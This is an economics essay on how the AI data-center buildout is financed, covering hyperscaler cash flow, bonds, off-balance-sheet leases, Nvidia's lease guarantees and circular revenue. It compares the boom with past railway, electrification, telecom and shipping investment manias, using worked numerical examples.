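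Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, is more relaxed about buying too much computing power. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes him as saying that if AI works overall, "plenty of other people want all our compute". Meta owns many of its data centers and has a large advertising business, whereas Anthropic depends on AI revenue to pay for capacity it has reserved.

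Some evidence supports Zuckerberg's view. On Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that a megawatt of computing power costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, that anyone could earn more than that by running freely available models, and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company whose own AI products fail could therefore rent its chips to a more successful rival at a profit. But Zuckerberg's view depends on AI working overall. If demand disappointed across the industry, Meta would be trying to rent out its chips at the same time as everyone else.

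## Cash flow, debt and supplier finance

Meta can afford to own idle chips because its advertising business brings in enough cash to pay for them. A company without such a business has to raise money from lenders or new shareholders, who may refuse or demand a higher return than the project can earn. GATE's planner doesn't face this problem, because it can put any share of the world's output into chips. Nor do the firms in Wachter and Wachter's model, because they can raise any amount at a given return.

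### Why outside money costs more

In 1958, the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that under ideal conditions a firm's value doesn't depend on how it raises money. With no taxes or bankruptcy costs, and with everyone equally well informed, an investment that is profitable when a firm uses its own cash is also profitable when the firm sells bonds or shares to fund it.

In practice, managers know more about their company than lenders do. Suppose half of the companies that ask for a loan are certain to repay it, and the other half have a 50% chance of repaying nothing. Lenders who can't tell them apart are repaid on three loans in four, so they have to charge everyone 40% to earn 5% on average. The safe companies then pay 40% for loans that would cost them 5% if lenders could identify them. If they stop borrowing, only the risky companies remain, and lenders would have to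 charge 110%. In 1981, Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss used similar reasoning to explain why lenders often turn borrowers away instead of raising the rate.

Debt also encourages a company's owners to take risks, because they keep the gains if a risky investment succeeds, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Lenders protect themselves with inspections, restrictions and claims on the company's property. These protections cost money, as do the bankers and lawyers who arrange the deal, so firms tend to spend their own cash first.

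### A spending limit in the worked example

A modeler can represent all this with a limit on what firms spend:

investment ≤ own cash + loans

If lenders fund a share L of all spending, firms can invest at most their own cash divided by (1 − L). Suppose firms in the worked example have $300 billion of their own cash in the year AI improves, that cash grows by 15% a year, and lenders fund 30% of spending.

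| Year | Own cash ($ billions) | Investment ($ billions) | Stock at end of year ($ billions) | Yearly earnings of one more dollar of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 429 | 879 | 57 cents |
| 2 | 345 | 493 | 1,152 | 48 cents |
| 3 | 397 | 567 | 1,431 | 41 cents |
| 4 | 456 | 427 | 1,500 | 40 cents |

Firms reach the desired stock of $1,500 billion in the fourth year, and spending then settles at the $375 billion needed for replacement. The limit delays the expansion but doesn't reduce its final size. At the end of the first year, another dollar of equipment would earn 57 cents and lose 25 cents to depreciation, a return of 32%. Firms would borrow more at 20% if lenders offered it.

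While the limit holds, spending grows at the same rate as the firms' cash, much as it would under a rule that fixed spending growth at 15%. Even if AI became ten times as valuable, firms would spend no more in the first year unless lenders responded by funding a larger share.

| Share of spending that lenders fund | Investment in year 1 ($ billions) | Year in which firms reach the desired stock |
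|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6 |
| 30% | 429 | 4 |
| 40% | 500 | 3 |
| 71% | 1,050 | 1 |

The result also depends on how much cash firms have to invest. Just after AI improves, the original $600 billion of equipment earns about $440 billion a year, more than the $300 billion of cash assumed in the example. If firms spent all of those earnings on new equipment and lenders still funded 30% of spending, firms would reach the desired stock in the second year. A financing limit therefore slows a boom most when the firms that want to build don't already earn money from AI, or when AI's earnings arrive late.

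### Lending against equipment

Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, gave a reason for the limit on loans. A borrower in their model can walk away from a debt, so lenders advance only what they could recover by seizing and selling the borrower's property:

loan × (1 + interest rate) ≤ value of the property when the loan falls due

Suppose a lender charges 7% on a one-year loan against new AI equipment. A dollar of equipment is worth 75 cents after a year, so the largest safe loan is 70 cents, if the lender could resell the equipment at full value. This is just short of the 71 cents that would let firms expand at once. A lender who advances only 30 cents is counting on recovering 32 cents, including interest, or about 43% of what the equipment is then worth. That caution is understandable because the market for used AI chips is thin.

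In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, borrowers use land both as collateral and for production. When its price falls, they can borrow less and so buy less land, which lowers the price further. The same spiral could affect chips. Suppose a company owns equipment worth $100 billion, owes $60 billion, and may not owe more than 60% of the equipment's value. If used prices fall by 20%, the equipment is worth $80 billion and supports only $48 billion of debt. To get back within the limit by selling equipment and repaying debt, the company has to sell $30 billion worth, more than a third of what it owns. Other companies with similar loans would be selling at the same time, which could lower prices further.

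The spiral is weaker if loans run for many years, because borrowers don't have to meet the test again each time prices move. This has become more relevant to data centers during 2026. According to PREA Quarterly (2026), a critic of data center finance who had worried about many loans falling due at once found six months later that the danger had receded, because developers had begun selling bonds. He still worried about the industry's dependence on a few customers, and about companies that fund short-lived assets with long-term debt.

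### Does cash flow limit investment in practice?

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, tested whether investment depends more on cash flow at companies that are short of cash, using data on American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that a company that pays almost no dividends is probably short of cash, and compared such companies with those that paid out more. They controlled for each company's prospects using the ratio of its market value to the cost of replacing its assets. An additional dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment at the companies that paid the lowest dividends, and 23 cents more at those that paid the highest.

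Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales challenged this in 1997. They read the annual reports of the 49 companies in the low-dividend group and judged that in 85% of the years the companies could have invested more. Within the group, investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the easiest access to money. They also argued that theory gives no reason to expect otherwise. The worked example shows how better access to credit can make investment respond more strongly to cash. Firms without loans invest one dollar more when they get another dollar of cash, but firms whose lenders fund 30% of spending invest $1.43 more.

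Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied that the 49 companies were too alike for such fine distinctions. Another difficulty is that high cash flow may simply reflect good prospects that a company's market value doesn't fully capture. When Timothy Erickson and Toni Whited corrected for errors in market value as a measure of prospects in 2000, the effect of cash flow disappeared. A 1997 study by Owen Lamont avoids this problem better, because the change in cash was unrelated to the investments it examined. It found that oil companies cut investment in their non-oil subsidiaries when the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

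A shortage of cash can reduce investment, but a close link between cash flow and spending doesn't prove that a company is short of money. The same caution applies to the record of the companies building AI data centers.

### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

For most of the boom, the five largest builders of AI infrastructure paid for it out of their own income. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), their combined capital spending passed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they pay for new equipment. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen in the third quarter, by extending growth trends of about 23% a year in operating cash flow and about 70% a year in capital spending paid in cash.

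The companies' financial positions differ widely. In the table, Oracle's figures cover its last full fiscal year and come from Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). The research firm GlobalData compiled the other figures, which appear in Gibson (2026), *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*. GlobalData doesn't give the periods they cover, which appear to be nine months for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta and one quarter for Microsoft.

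| Company | Apparent period | Free cash flow ($ billions) | Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow | When spending passes cash flow, on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | −23.7 | 174% | Already passed |
| Amazon | January to September 2026 | −61.8 | 154% | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | January to September 2026 | −4.8 | 104% | Early 2027 |
| Meta | January to September 2026 | 13.8 | Below 100% | Third quarter of 2027 |
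| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | 18.6 | Below 100% | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet reached the point earlier than the trend implied. It had a surplus of $48.7 billion in the same period a year earlier. Oracle's share was only 47% in its 2022 fiscal year. Microsoft's position depends partly on whether finance leases are counted. Free cash flow leaves out equipment acquired through these long leases, which work much like purchases on credit. With them included, Microsoft's capital spending in its fiscal second quarter was $37.5 billion, against operating cash flow of $35.8 billion.

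All five companies remain profitable. A company pays for a server upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the server's life, so a sudden rise in spending reduces its cash long before it reduces its reported profit.

Companies can't spend all of this cash on data centers, because they also pay dividends. Moody's estimated in late November that the five companies and CoreWeave would spend $800 billion in 2026. 金融界 reports that they generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June. If they generated the same amount in 2026, they would need $156 billion from outside. That is about a fifth of their spending, less than the 30% that lenders fund in the worked example.

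If Epoch AI's trends continue, outside money would have to cover 28% of spending one year after spending passes cash flow, 48% after two years and 62% after three. Lenders may be willing to provide that much, but the companies can't sustain the trend in spending for long on their own income.

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, reported in December that after the latest round of company results, analysts had raised their forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for operating cash flow. According to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), the five companies' capital spending is now expected to use up all their operating cash flow over those three years.

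*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), from S&P Global Ratings, the credit rating arm of the same group, is more pessimistic about individual companies. The agency adds SpaceX to make six companies and expects all six, including Microsoft, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029. It generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 while growth in capital spending slows. If those changes came a year late, the companies would have to raise money to cover another year's shortfall.

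An analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) gives a smaller estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are expected to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The $1.8 trillion total looks low, since Moody's expects its six companies to spend more than that by the end of 2027.

### Bonds and credit ratings

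BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found in March that corporate bonds were the hyperscalers' main source of outside financing. By June 10, the five largest builders had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings. (An investment-grade rating means that a rating agency considers default unlikely.) With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry will borrow more than the governments of some large rich countries, including the United Kingdom. JPMorgan expects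 companies to raise $450 billion for AI investment from the public investment-grade market in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026 (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026)).

These sums are large for the bond market but modest for the borrowers. Analysts expect the five companies' net debt (what they owe minus the cash they hold) to be $311 billion at the end of fiscal 2027 and $285 billion a year later, up from August forecasts of $231 billion and $141 billion. The 2028 forecast has doubled in three months but is still less than half the cash that Moody's counted for a single year.

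Credit ratings show which companies could borrow more. Before July, S&P Global Ratings gave Microsoft its highest rating, AAA, and Alphabet the next one down, AA+. Oracle had BBB with a negative outlook, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. BBB is the second-lowest investment-grade rating. S&P downgraded Oracle in July, after Oracle said it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027. S&P had forecast $60 billion and said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required". It now expects Oracle to fall nearly $42 billion short of covering its spending that year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion (PPC Land).

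A downgrade to speculative grade would matter more than most one-step downgrades, because many pension funds and insurers can hold only investment-grade bonds. Borrowing costs rise gradually as a rating worsens, but at that boundary the number of possible lenders also drops. A modeler could represent this with a required return that rises with debt up to a fixed borrowing limit.

### Leases that have not begun

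Much of what these companies owe is missing from their reported debt. A company can sign a 15-year lease for a data center that doesn't exist yet. Under American accounting rules, the lease goes onto its balance sheet only when the landlord hands the building over. Until then, the obligation appears in a footnote.

In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), Moody's examined the footnotes for the end of 2025. The five largest builders had signed $662 billion of leases that had not begun, according to Fortune (2026). Bisnow reports that this equaled 113% of their debt as Moody's measures it. By the middle of 2026, these leases had grown to $1 trillion and the debt to about $770 billion, which raised the ratio to about 130%.

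The leases are part of $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its debt figure. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together at more than $4 trillion.

A company that has promised to rent a building from 2028 gets the use of the building in return and will presumably earn money with it, so not all of these commitments should be treated as hidden debt. But like debt, the promise is hard to escape if demand falls. Leasing also changes how financing limits work in a model, because the landlord pays for construction. The landlord can borrow because a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating has promised the rent, so the hyperscaler's creditworthiness, rather than its cash, limits how much it can build. Van Nieuwerburgh's paper describes a similar arrangement between AI labs and hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public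 credit ratings, and by getting computing power through hyperscalers they in effect rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

### A special-purpose company in Louisiana

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes in detail how Meta is financing Hyperion, a data center project of about two gigawatts that will cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025. Beignet is a special-purpose company, which means it exists only to own one project and owe its debts.

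Debt covers about 90% of the project's cost, whereas Meta's own debt was 25% of its total funding at book value at the end of 2025. Lenders accept the higher level because Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. Meta can leave at each renewal date. If it does, the owners sell the property, and Meta must cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price under a residual value guarantee. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the property sold for $14 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion.

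Meta will either stay and pay rent or leave and perhaps pay under the guarantee, yet accounting rules let it keep both obligations off its balance sheet until one of them materializes. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's rating, but they pay 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta pays the difference, more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, through higher rent.

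Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta gains far more than this by keeping the debt off its books, because investors value it like a fast-growing software company rather than an infrastructure builder. That gain depends on investors not looking closely. Meta owes about the same amount wherever the debt is recorded, and Moody's and others have now published estimates of its off-balance-sheet obligations.

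In the worked example, paying one percentage point more on all funding would barely change the desired stock, as with a similar rise in interest rates. The amount firms can borrow matters more. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the usual debt on data center buildings and power equipment at 70% to 80% of their value. Companies mostly buy chips with their own money. Buildings and power make up about a third of a project's cost, so if lenders fund 80% of that part and none of the chips, they fund about 27% of the whole. This is close to the 30% share at which firms do not reach their desired stock until the fourth year. To remove the limit entirely, lenders would also have to fund about two thirds of the cost of the chips.

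In November 2026, SpaceX arranged a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips (Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026)). Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans of this kind with aircraft leasing but notes that chips become obsolete much sooner, so the lender could lose more if the borrower stops paying.

### Private credit

Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies instead of going through banks or the public bond market, play a large part in these deals. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers' additional computing needs would require $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. It expected about 40% of the total to come from debt, with about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds, and $150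 billion from securities that pool many loans. Hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026 alone have already exceeded the estimate for corporate bonds, so they have relied on public markets much more than Morgan Stanley expected.

Some private credit funds have become more selective about AI projects because they are concerned about borrowers' credit quality. The Bank of England warns that trouble at one company can affect financing terms for similar projects elsewhere. A financing limit that varies with lending conditions is therefore more realistic than a fixed percentage. In the worked example, a fall in lenders' share from 40% to 30% in the first year would cut spending from $500 billion to $429 billion, even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

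Investors also find it hard to see who would bear a loss. According to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank of England describes special-purpose companies that rely on hyperscalers' leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, an arrangement that makes it hard to judge whether the hyperscalers could meet all their promises at once. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that lenders who plan to sell their loans have less reason to check them carefully.

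### How Nvidia supports its customers' borrowing

Suppliers can help customers pay for equipment, as makers of telecom equipment did around 2000. Nvidia's largest arrangement of this kind supports data centers that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026) traces this arrangement through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) gives Nvidia's own description.

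1. SB Energy plans nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI will rent them for 20 years, and with some exceptions they will contain only Nvidia equipment.
2. The landlord's lenders depend on rent from OpenAI, which loses money and has no public credit rating. Many would refuse to lend on that basis or would charge a great deal.
3. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee the value of the buildings up to a total of $105 billion. The same day, it paid SB Energy $1.5 billion in advance for shares.
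4. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins on January 31, 2028. Its exposure rises as buildings open, then falls over 20 years as OpenAI pays the rent.
5. If OpenAI defaults, the landlord has to give notice and allow time to put things right. Nvidia then checks the claim and may choose a remedy. Only after this does it owe its main payment.

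Nvidia said in November that it had paid nothing under its guarantees, which cover up to $118 billion across all customers. It had also committed $23 billion, mostly to buy shares in other companies, and that money can come due even if every customer pays on time.

The cap on Nvidia's guarantees of the Ohio leases is about $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice what buildings and power equipment cost, presumably because it covers many years of rent. At Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a typical AI campus, the nine buildings would hold about $119 billion of computing equipment, mostly servers built around AI processors. If there were a one-in-five chance that Nvidia had to pay, and it then paid half the maximum, the expected cost would be about $10 billion. A 9% profit on the equipment would more than cover that, provided Nvidia would not have made the sales otherwise. Nvidia would probably sell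 replacements too, since the leases last much longer than chips do.

A supplier can take credit risks that a bank can't. Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make, and lets the customer pay later. If a customer who defaults pays nothing, the chipmaker breaks even with a 40% chance of payment, while a bank that lends the same customer $10 billion at 7% needs a chance of about 93%. The chipmaker loses this advantage during a shortage, when it could sell the same chips to someone else for cash. Nvidia's guarantees therefore make more sense as a way to secure demand for 2028 and later, when chips may be easier to get.

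The guarantee protects some lenders better than others. Perera points out that a landlord can sell a building together with its lease and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If OpenAI then defaulted, the new owner and its bank would have an empty building, while any payment from Nvidia would go to the previous owner. None of the filings shows that a landlord has done this.

Other lenders have asked Nvidia for larger guarantees. In August, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, obtained statements of interest from investment firms including Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock in providing up to $500 billion for Nvidia's customers. According to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*, a German account of Wall Street Journal reporting, the firms had no obligation to lend, and none of the money had arrived by November. Huang wanted Nvidia to guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost,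 but investors demanded more for weaker borrowers. In a $35 billion deal for Anthropic, the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed about 85%.

Nvidia has also given customers with strong credit ratings longer to pay. Its customers owed it $81 billion in late October, and the average time they took to pay had risen from 60 days to 64. Nvidia attributes the increase partly to the launch of its new Rubin chips, so the slower payment is weak evidence that customers are short of money.

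### Circular revenue

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue. It has its money back, but it has in effect exchanged the chips for shares whose value depends on whether the lab finds paying users. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence of demand for AI, because no user has paid for anything yet.

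Guarantees are less circular than this, since outside lenders put up the money and the supplier pays only if something goes wrong. But they still connect companies that all depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell short, OpenAI might miss its rent just as other customers stopped ordering chips, and Nvidia would then have to pay out while its own income was falling. A one-in-five chance of paying is therefore more costly to Nvidia than the expected payout of $10 billion implies.

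The cloud companies Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of services they have yet to provide. S&P Global Market Intelligence estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which lose money, account for about $1 trillion of this, or 40%. Lenders who treat these contracts as evidence of demand are relying heavily on two companies that need investors to keep funding them. This risk would shrink if the labs' revenue grew fast enough to cover what they owe. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 suggests that this is possible, and the payments are not all due at once.

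Circular finance also complicates Wachter and Wachter's method, which infers firms' beliefs about AI from their spending. When a supplier bears part of the risk, the buyer loses less if AI disappoints and can invest with less confidence, while the supplier profits from the sale itself. The buyer's spending is then weaker evidence of how much it expects AI to earn. The problem is probably small for the years up to 2025, when the five companies in their data mostly used their own cash, but it will grow if buyers finance more of their equipment through guarantees and special-purpose companies.

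### Which companies are short of money

Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, and its business still brings in more cash than it pays out for capital projects. Meta also has cash to spare, but it chose a more expensive way to fund its Hyperion data center to protect its share price. Alphabet now spends slightly more cash than it earns, but its AA+ credit rating lets it borrow the difference easily.

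Amazon depends much more on outside money, with a shortfall of $61.8 billion over what appears to be nine months, but it has no obvious difficulty raising the money. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that Moody's thinks most of the large companies can handle more debt. Moody's had already published *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* in August. Companies that buy back their own shares could also stop doing so before they cut spending on data centers.

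Oracle is under the most pressure of the five. Its shares fell 36% between the start of the year and July, and in fiscal 2026 it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from new shares. But it plans to spend at least 60% more in fiscal 2027 than the year before, which it couldn't do if it had run out of lenders. Oracle pays more to borrow and has less room for error, and the next downgrade could limit how much it can invest. An economist who judged these companies only by how closely their spending follows their cash flow would conclude that Oracle is the least constrained of the five, which is the kind of mistake Kaplan and Zingales warned about.

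The companies that lenders turn away are mostly smaller. Marc Rowan, the head of Apollo, said many neoclouds, the specialist companies that rent out AI chips, would struggle to find financing without Nvidia's guarantees. Nvidia has promised neoclouds another $32 billion, but only if they first raise money elsewhere and get their capacity running. CoreWeave is better placed than most because it has long contracts and customer prepayments. AI labs without credit ratings also depend on others, as in the Ohio and Broadcom deals.

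When an AI lab can't borrow to build its own data center, it can rent from Microsoft or Amazon, which can build one instead, so total spending on computing power may not fall by much. This works only while the largest companies have money to spare. Moody's analysts say that if cash continues to lag behind investment, higher financing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with less financial flexibility.

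## Past investment manias as a guide

Railway, power and telephone companies once spent more on a new technology than their customers brought in, as Oracle and Amazon do now. Economists compare such surges by measuring investment as a share of GDP, to account for the smaller size of earlier economies.

The table covers four investment surges. The British shares are based on yearly estimates in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The peak for American railways comes from Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026).

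| Surge | Share of GDP at the start | Share of GDP at the peak | Years between | Main sources of money | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1.0% (1844) | 7.3% (1847) | 3 | Individuals buying shares | Low traffic and dividends | A national network |
| American railways | Uncertain | Nearly 5% (early 1870s) | Up to 7 | Bonds | A bank failure in 1873 | A network that kept growing until 1916 |
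| American electrification | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | About 40 for electricity to spread | Bonds and shares of power companies | The Depression of the 1930s | The power grid and electric factories |
| American telecom | 0.6% (1995) | 1.2% to 1.5% (2000) | 5 | Bonds, shares and loans from equipment makers | Unused capacity and falling prices | Fiber-optic cable for later internet traffic |

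### British railways in the 1840s

The British surge was the largest and fastest of the four, and Odlyzko's estimates make it possible to follow it year by year.

| Year | Railway investment (£ millions) | Share of GDP | Railway revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,833 |
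| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 1,918 |

British railway investment rose almost ninefold in three years, or about 106% a year. Construction delays explain part of the timing. Parliament had to approve each line, and approvals peaked in 1846 at 4,538 miles, a year before spending peaked. In 1850 Parliament approved only 8 miles, but companies still spent as much as in 1845. Investors had already put so much into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return was better than abandoning them and getting nothing.

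Railways made up half of all British investment in 1847. Other investment still rose faster than prices, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, so the boom didn't obviously crowd out other projects.

Almost all the money for the railways came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors hoped for returns of 10%, when government bonds paid about 3%. As the network more than doubled between 1845 and 1848, revenue per mile fell by 27%. Average dividends on ordinary shares were only 1.83% in 1850, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024). Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the shortage of traffic from information that newspapers had already published.

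His two works give different totals. In 2010 he put the total at the equivalent of perhaps $4 trillion in a US economy of $15 trillion, or about 27% of a year's GDP. In 2024 he put it at 15% to 20%. The yearly figures in the table add up to nearly 30%, and the three biggest years alone come to 18%, so his totals may cover different periods.

A modeler who used either total as a limit on yearly spending would set the limit far too high. This kind of confusion might explain a claim that US railway spending peaked at about 20% of GDP. The online commenter tripletao asked other forum users to find the source of that claim.

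### American railways

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. According to Ahamed, construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at $400 million a year. The investment firm Alhambra Partners puts the peak higher, at nearly 6% of GDP.

Bonds paid for more than three quarters of the construction, so a railway whose revenue fell could quickly go bankrupt. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, but had raised only $14 million by early 1873. The Franco-Prussian War had disrupted the European markets that usually bought American railway bonds, and fewer than a third of the 350 American railway companies were paying dividends. Cooke covered the gap with his own depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time.

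On September 18, 1873, New York's largest banks stopped lending to the railway financier Jay Cooke, and his bank closed. Within two years, US railways had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds and had almost stopped building new lines.

Railways were still very useful after lenders withdrew. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found that US GDP would have been 25% lower in 1890 without them, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020). Pereira, Hausman and Pereira estimate in *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* that each dollar of railway investment before the Civil War added $4.20 to GDP, a return of 15.5% a year if a railway lasts ten years. Much of this gain went to farmers and manufacturers who shipped goods, while many bondholders lost money. A planner who counted everyone's income would have kept building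 after private investors stopped.

Railway building boomed twice more, in 1881 and 1893, and each boom ended in a bust. Wachter and Wachter call the railways the closest historical parallel to AI data centers. They note that US track peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916 and that about 63% of it was later abandoned, mainly because of cars and highways. The abandonment came decades after the boom, so they don't count it as evidence that the original investment was a mistake.

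### Electricity and telecom

Electrification is hard to compare with the railways because power companies, factories and households each paid for part of it. Wachter and Wachter cite research finding that electricity took about 40 years to spread from power companies to the rest of the economy. The economic historian Paul David blamed much of the delay on factory design. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big savings came from putting a small motor on each machine and changing the factory layout, which many owners did only when they built a new factory.

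Companies adopting AI may face similar delays. Power companies also grew by borrowing through layers of holding companies, and Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932.

Telecom investment grew faster. American telecom companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about 21% a year. The 2000 total was about 1.2% of GDP, though Wachter and Wachter put the peak at about 1.5%. Ahamed's figures, which cover all information technology, rise from 3% to nearly 5% of GDP over the same years.

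Executives at WorldCom, a large telecom company, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko and a colleague estimated at the time that it was doubling about once a year. A company that built for traffic three years ahead would have needed eight times its current capacity at the slower rate and almost 2,000 times at the faster one. By a widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of the fiber was in use in 2002.

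Odlyzko ranks the American long-distance fiber networks and Europe's auctions of mobile phone licenses as the two largest investment losses of the period, at around $100 billion each. But the license money went to governments and didn't pay for any construction, so a modeler shouldn't count it as investment.

Equipment makers kept the telecom boom going by lending to their customers. In 1998 Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company building a wireless network. Winstar spent much of the money on Lucent's equipment, so Lucent reported sales before Winstar had shown that it could repay. In 2001 Lucent refused to lend more and Winstar filed for bankruptcy, so Lucent lost both the loan and the customer.

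Many other young telecom companies were also failing because of too much capacity, so equipment makers could not offset bad loans with good ones. Nvidia's guarantees of its customers' leases carry a similar risk.

### How good news can lower a share price

Theories of stock market bubbles are relevant to investment because rising share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi describe how a bubble could arise among sensible investors. A new technology is small at first, and its failure would hurt only the companies that make it, so investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares. If the technology does well enough for the whole economy to adopt it, everyone's income depends on how productive it is. Investors can no longer avoid that risk, so they demand a higher return, and the shares fall even though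 the technology is succeeding.

In their model, the size of this effect is

price if the economy adopts today ÷ price if it never adopts = e^(−γ × σ² × A²)

Here γ is risk aversion, with a standard value of 4, and σ measures investors' uncertainty about how much the technology adds to yearly growth. A measures how strongly extra growth affects wealth at a fixed final date, when people consume everything. A is about 7.3 with ten years left. Adoption then lowers the share price by about 8% if σ is two percentage points and by 29% if σ is four. Over the whole revolution, better expected profits raise the share price, while the approach of adoption lowers it.

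Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its published code. They found that the boom and crash in prices depend on the economy having a single preset date on which to adopt the technology or reject it forever. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outcome from permanent rejection to immediate adoption, and the extra risk arrives all at once. If firms can adopt whenever they like, good news moves the expected adoption date gradually and prices keep rising. The bubble then reappears only under settings that Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible.

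They also checked the dot-com crash. The theory implies that prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but profits fell sharply along with prices. In March 2026, they found that AI companies' profits and prices were rising together.

### Firms that forget about their rivals

Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied investment in cargo ships that carry coal, grain and iron ore. In 2001, a five-year-old ship of a common size rented for $5,325 a day and sold for $14 million. By December 2007 it rented for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million, and by 2011 both figures had nearly returned to their old levels. Shipbuilders need 18 to 36 months to deliver a ship, so rents rose sharply while owners waited. Outstanding orders grew from under 10% of the fleet to over 75%.

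Owners who bought when rents were high could expect poor returns. The predictable return over the following year, relative to a safe investment, ranged from −43% to +16%. Changing attitudes to risk can't easily explain why anyone would knowingly accept −43%, though they could explain some of the variation. Greenwood and Hanson instead fitted a model in which owners expect 80% of a surge in demand to last into the next year, when only 68% does, and anticipate only about half of their rivals' response.

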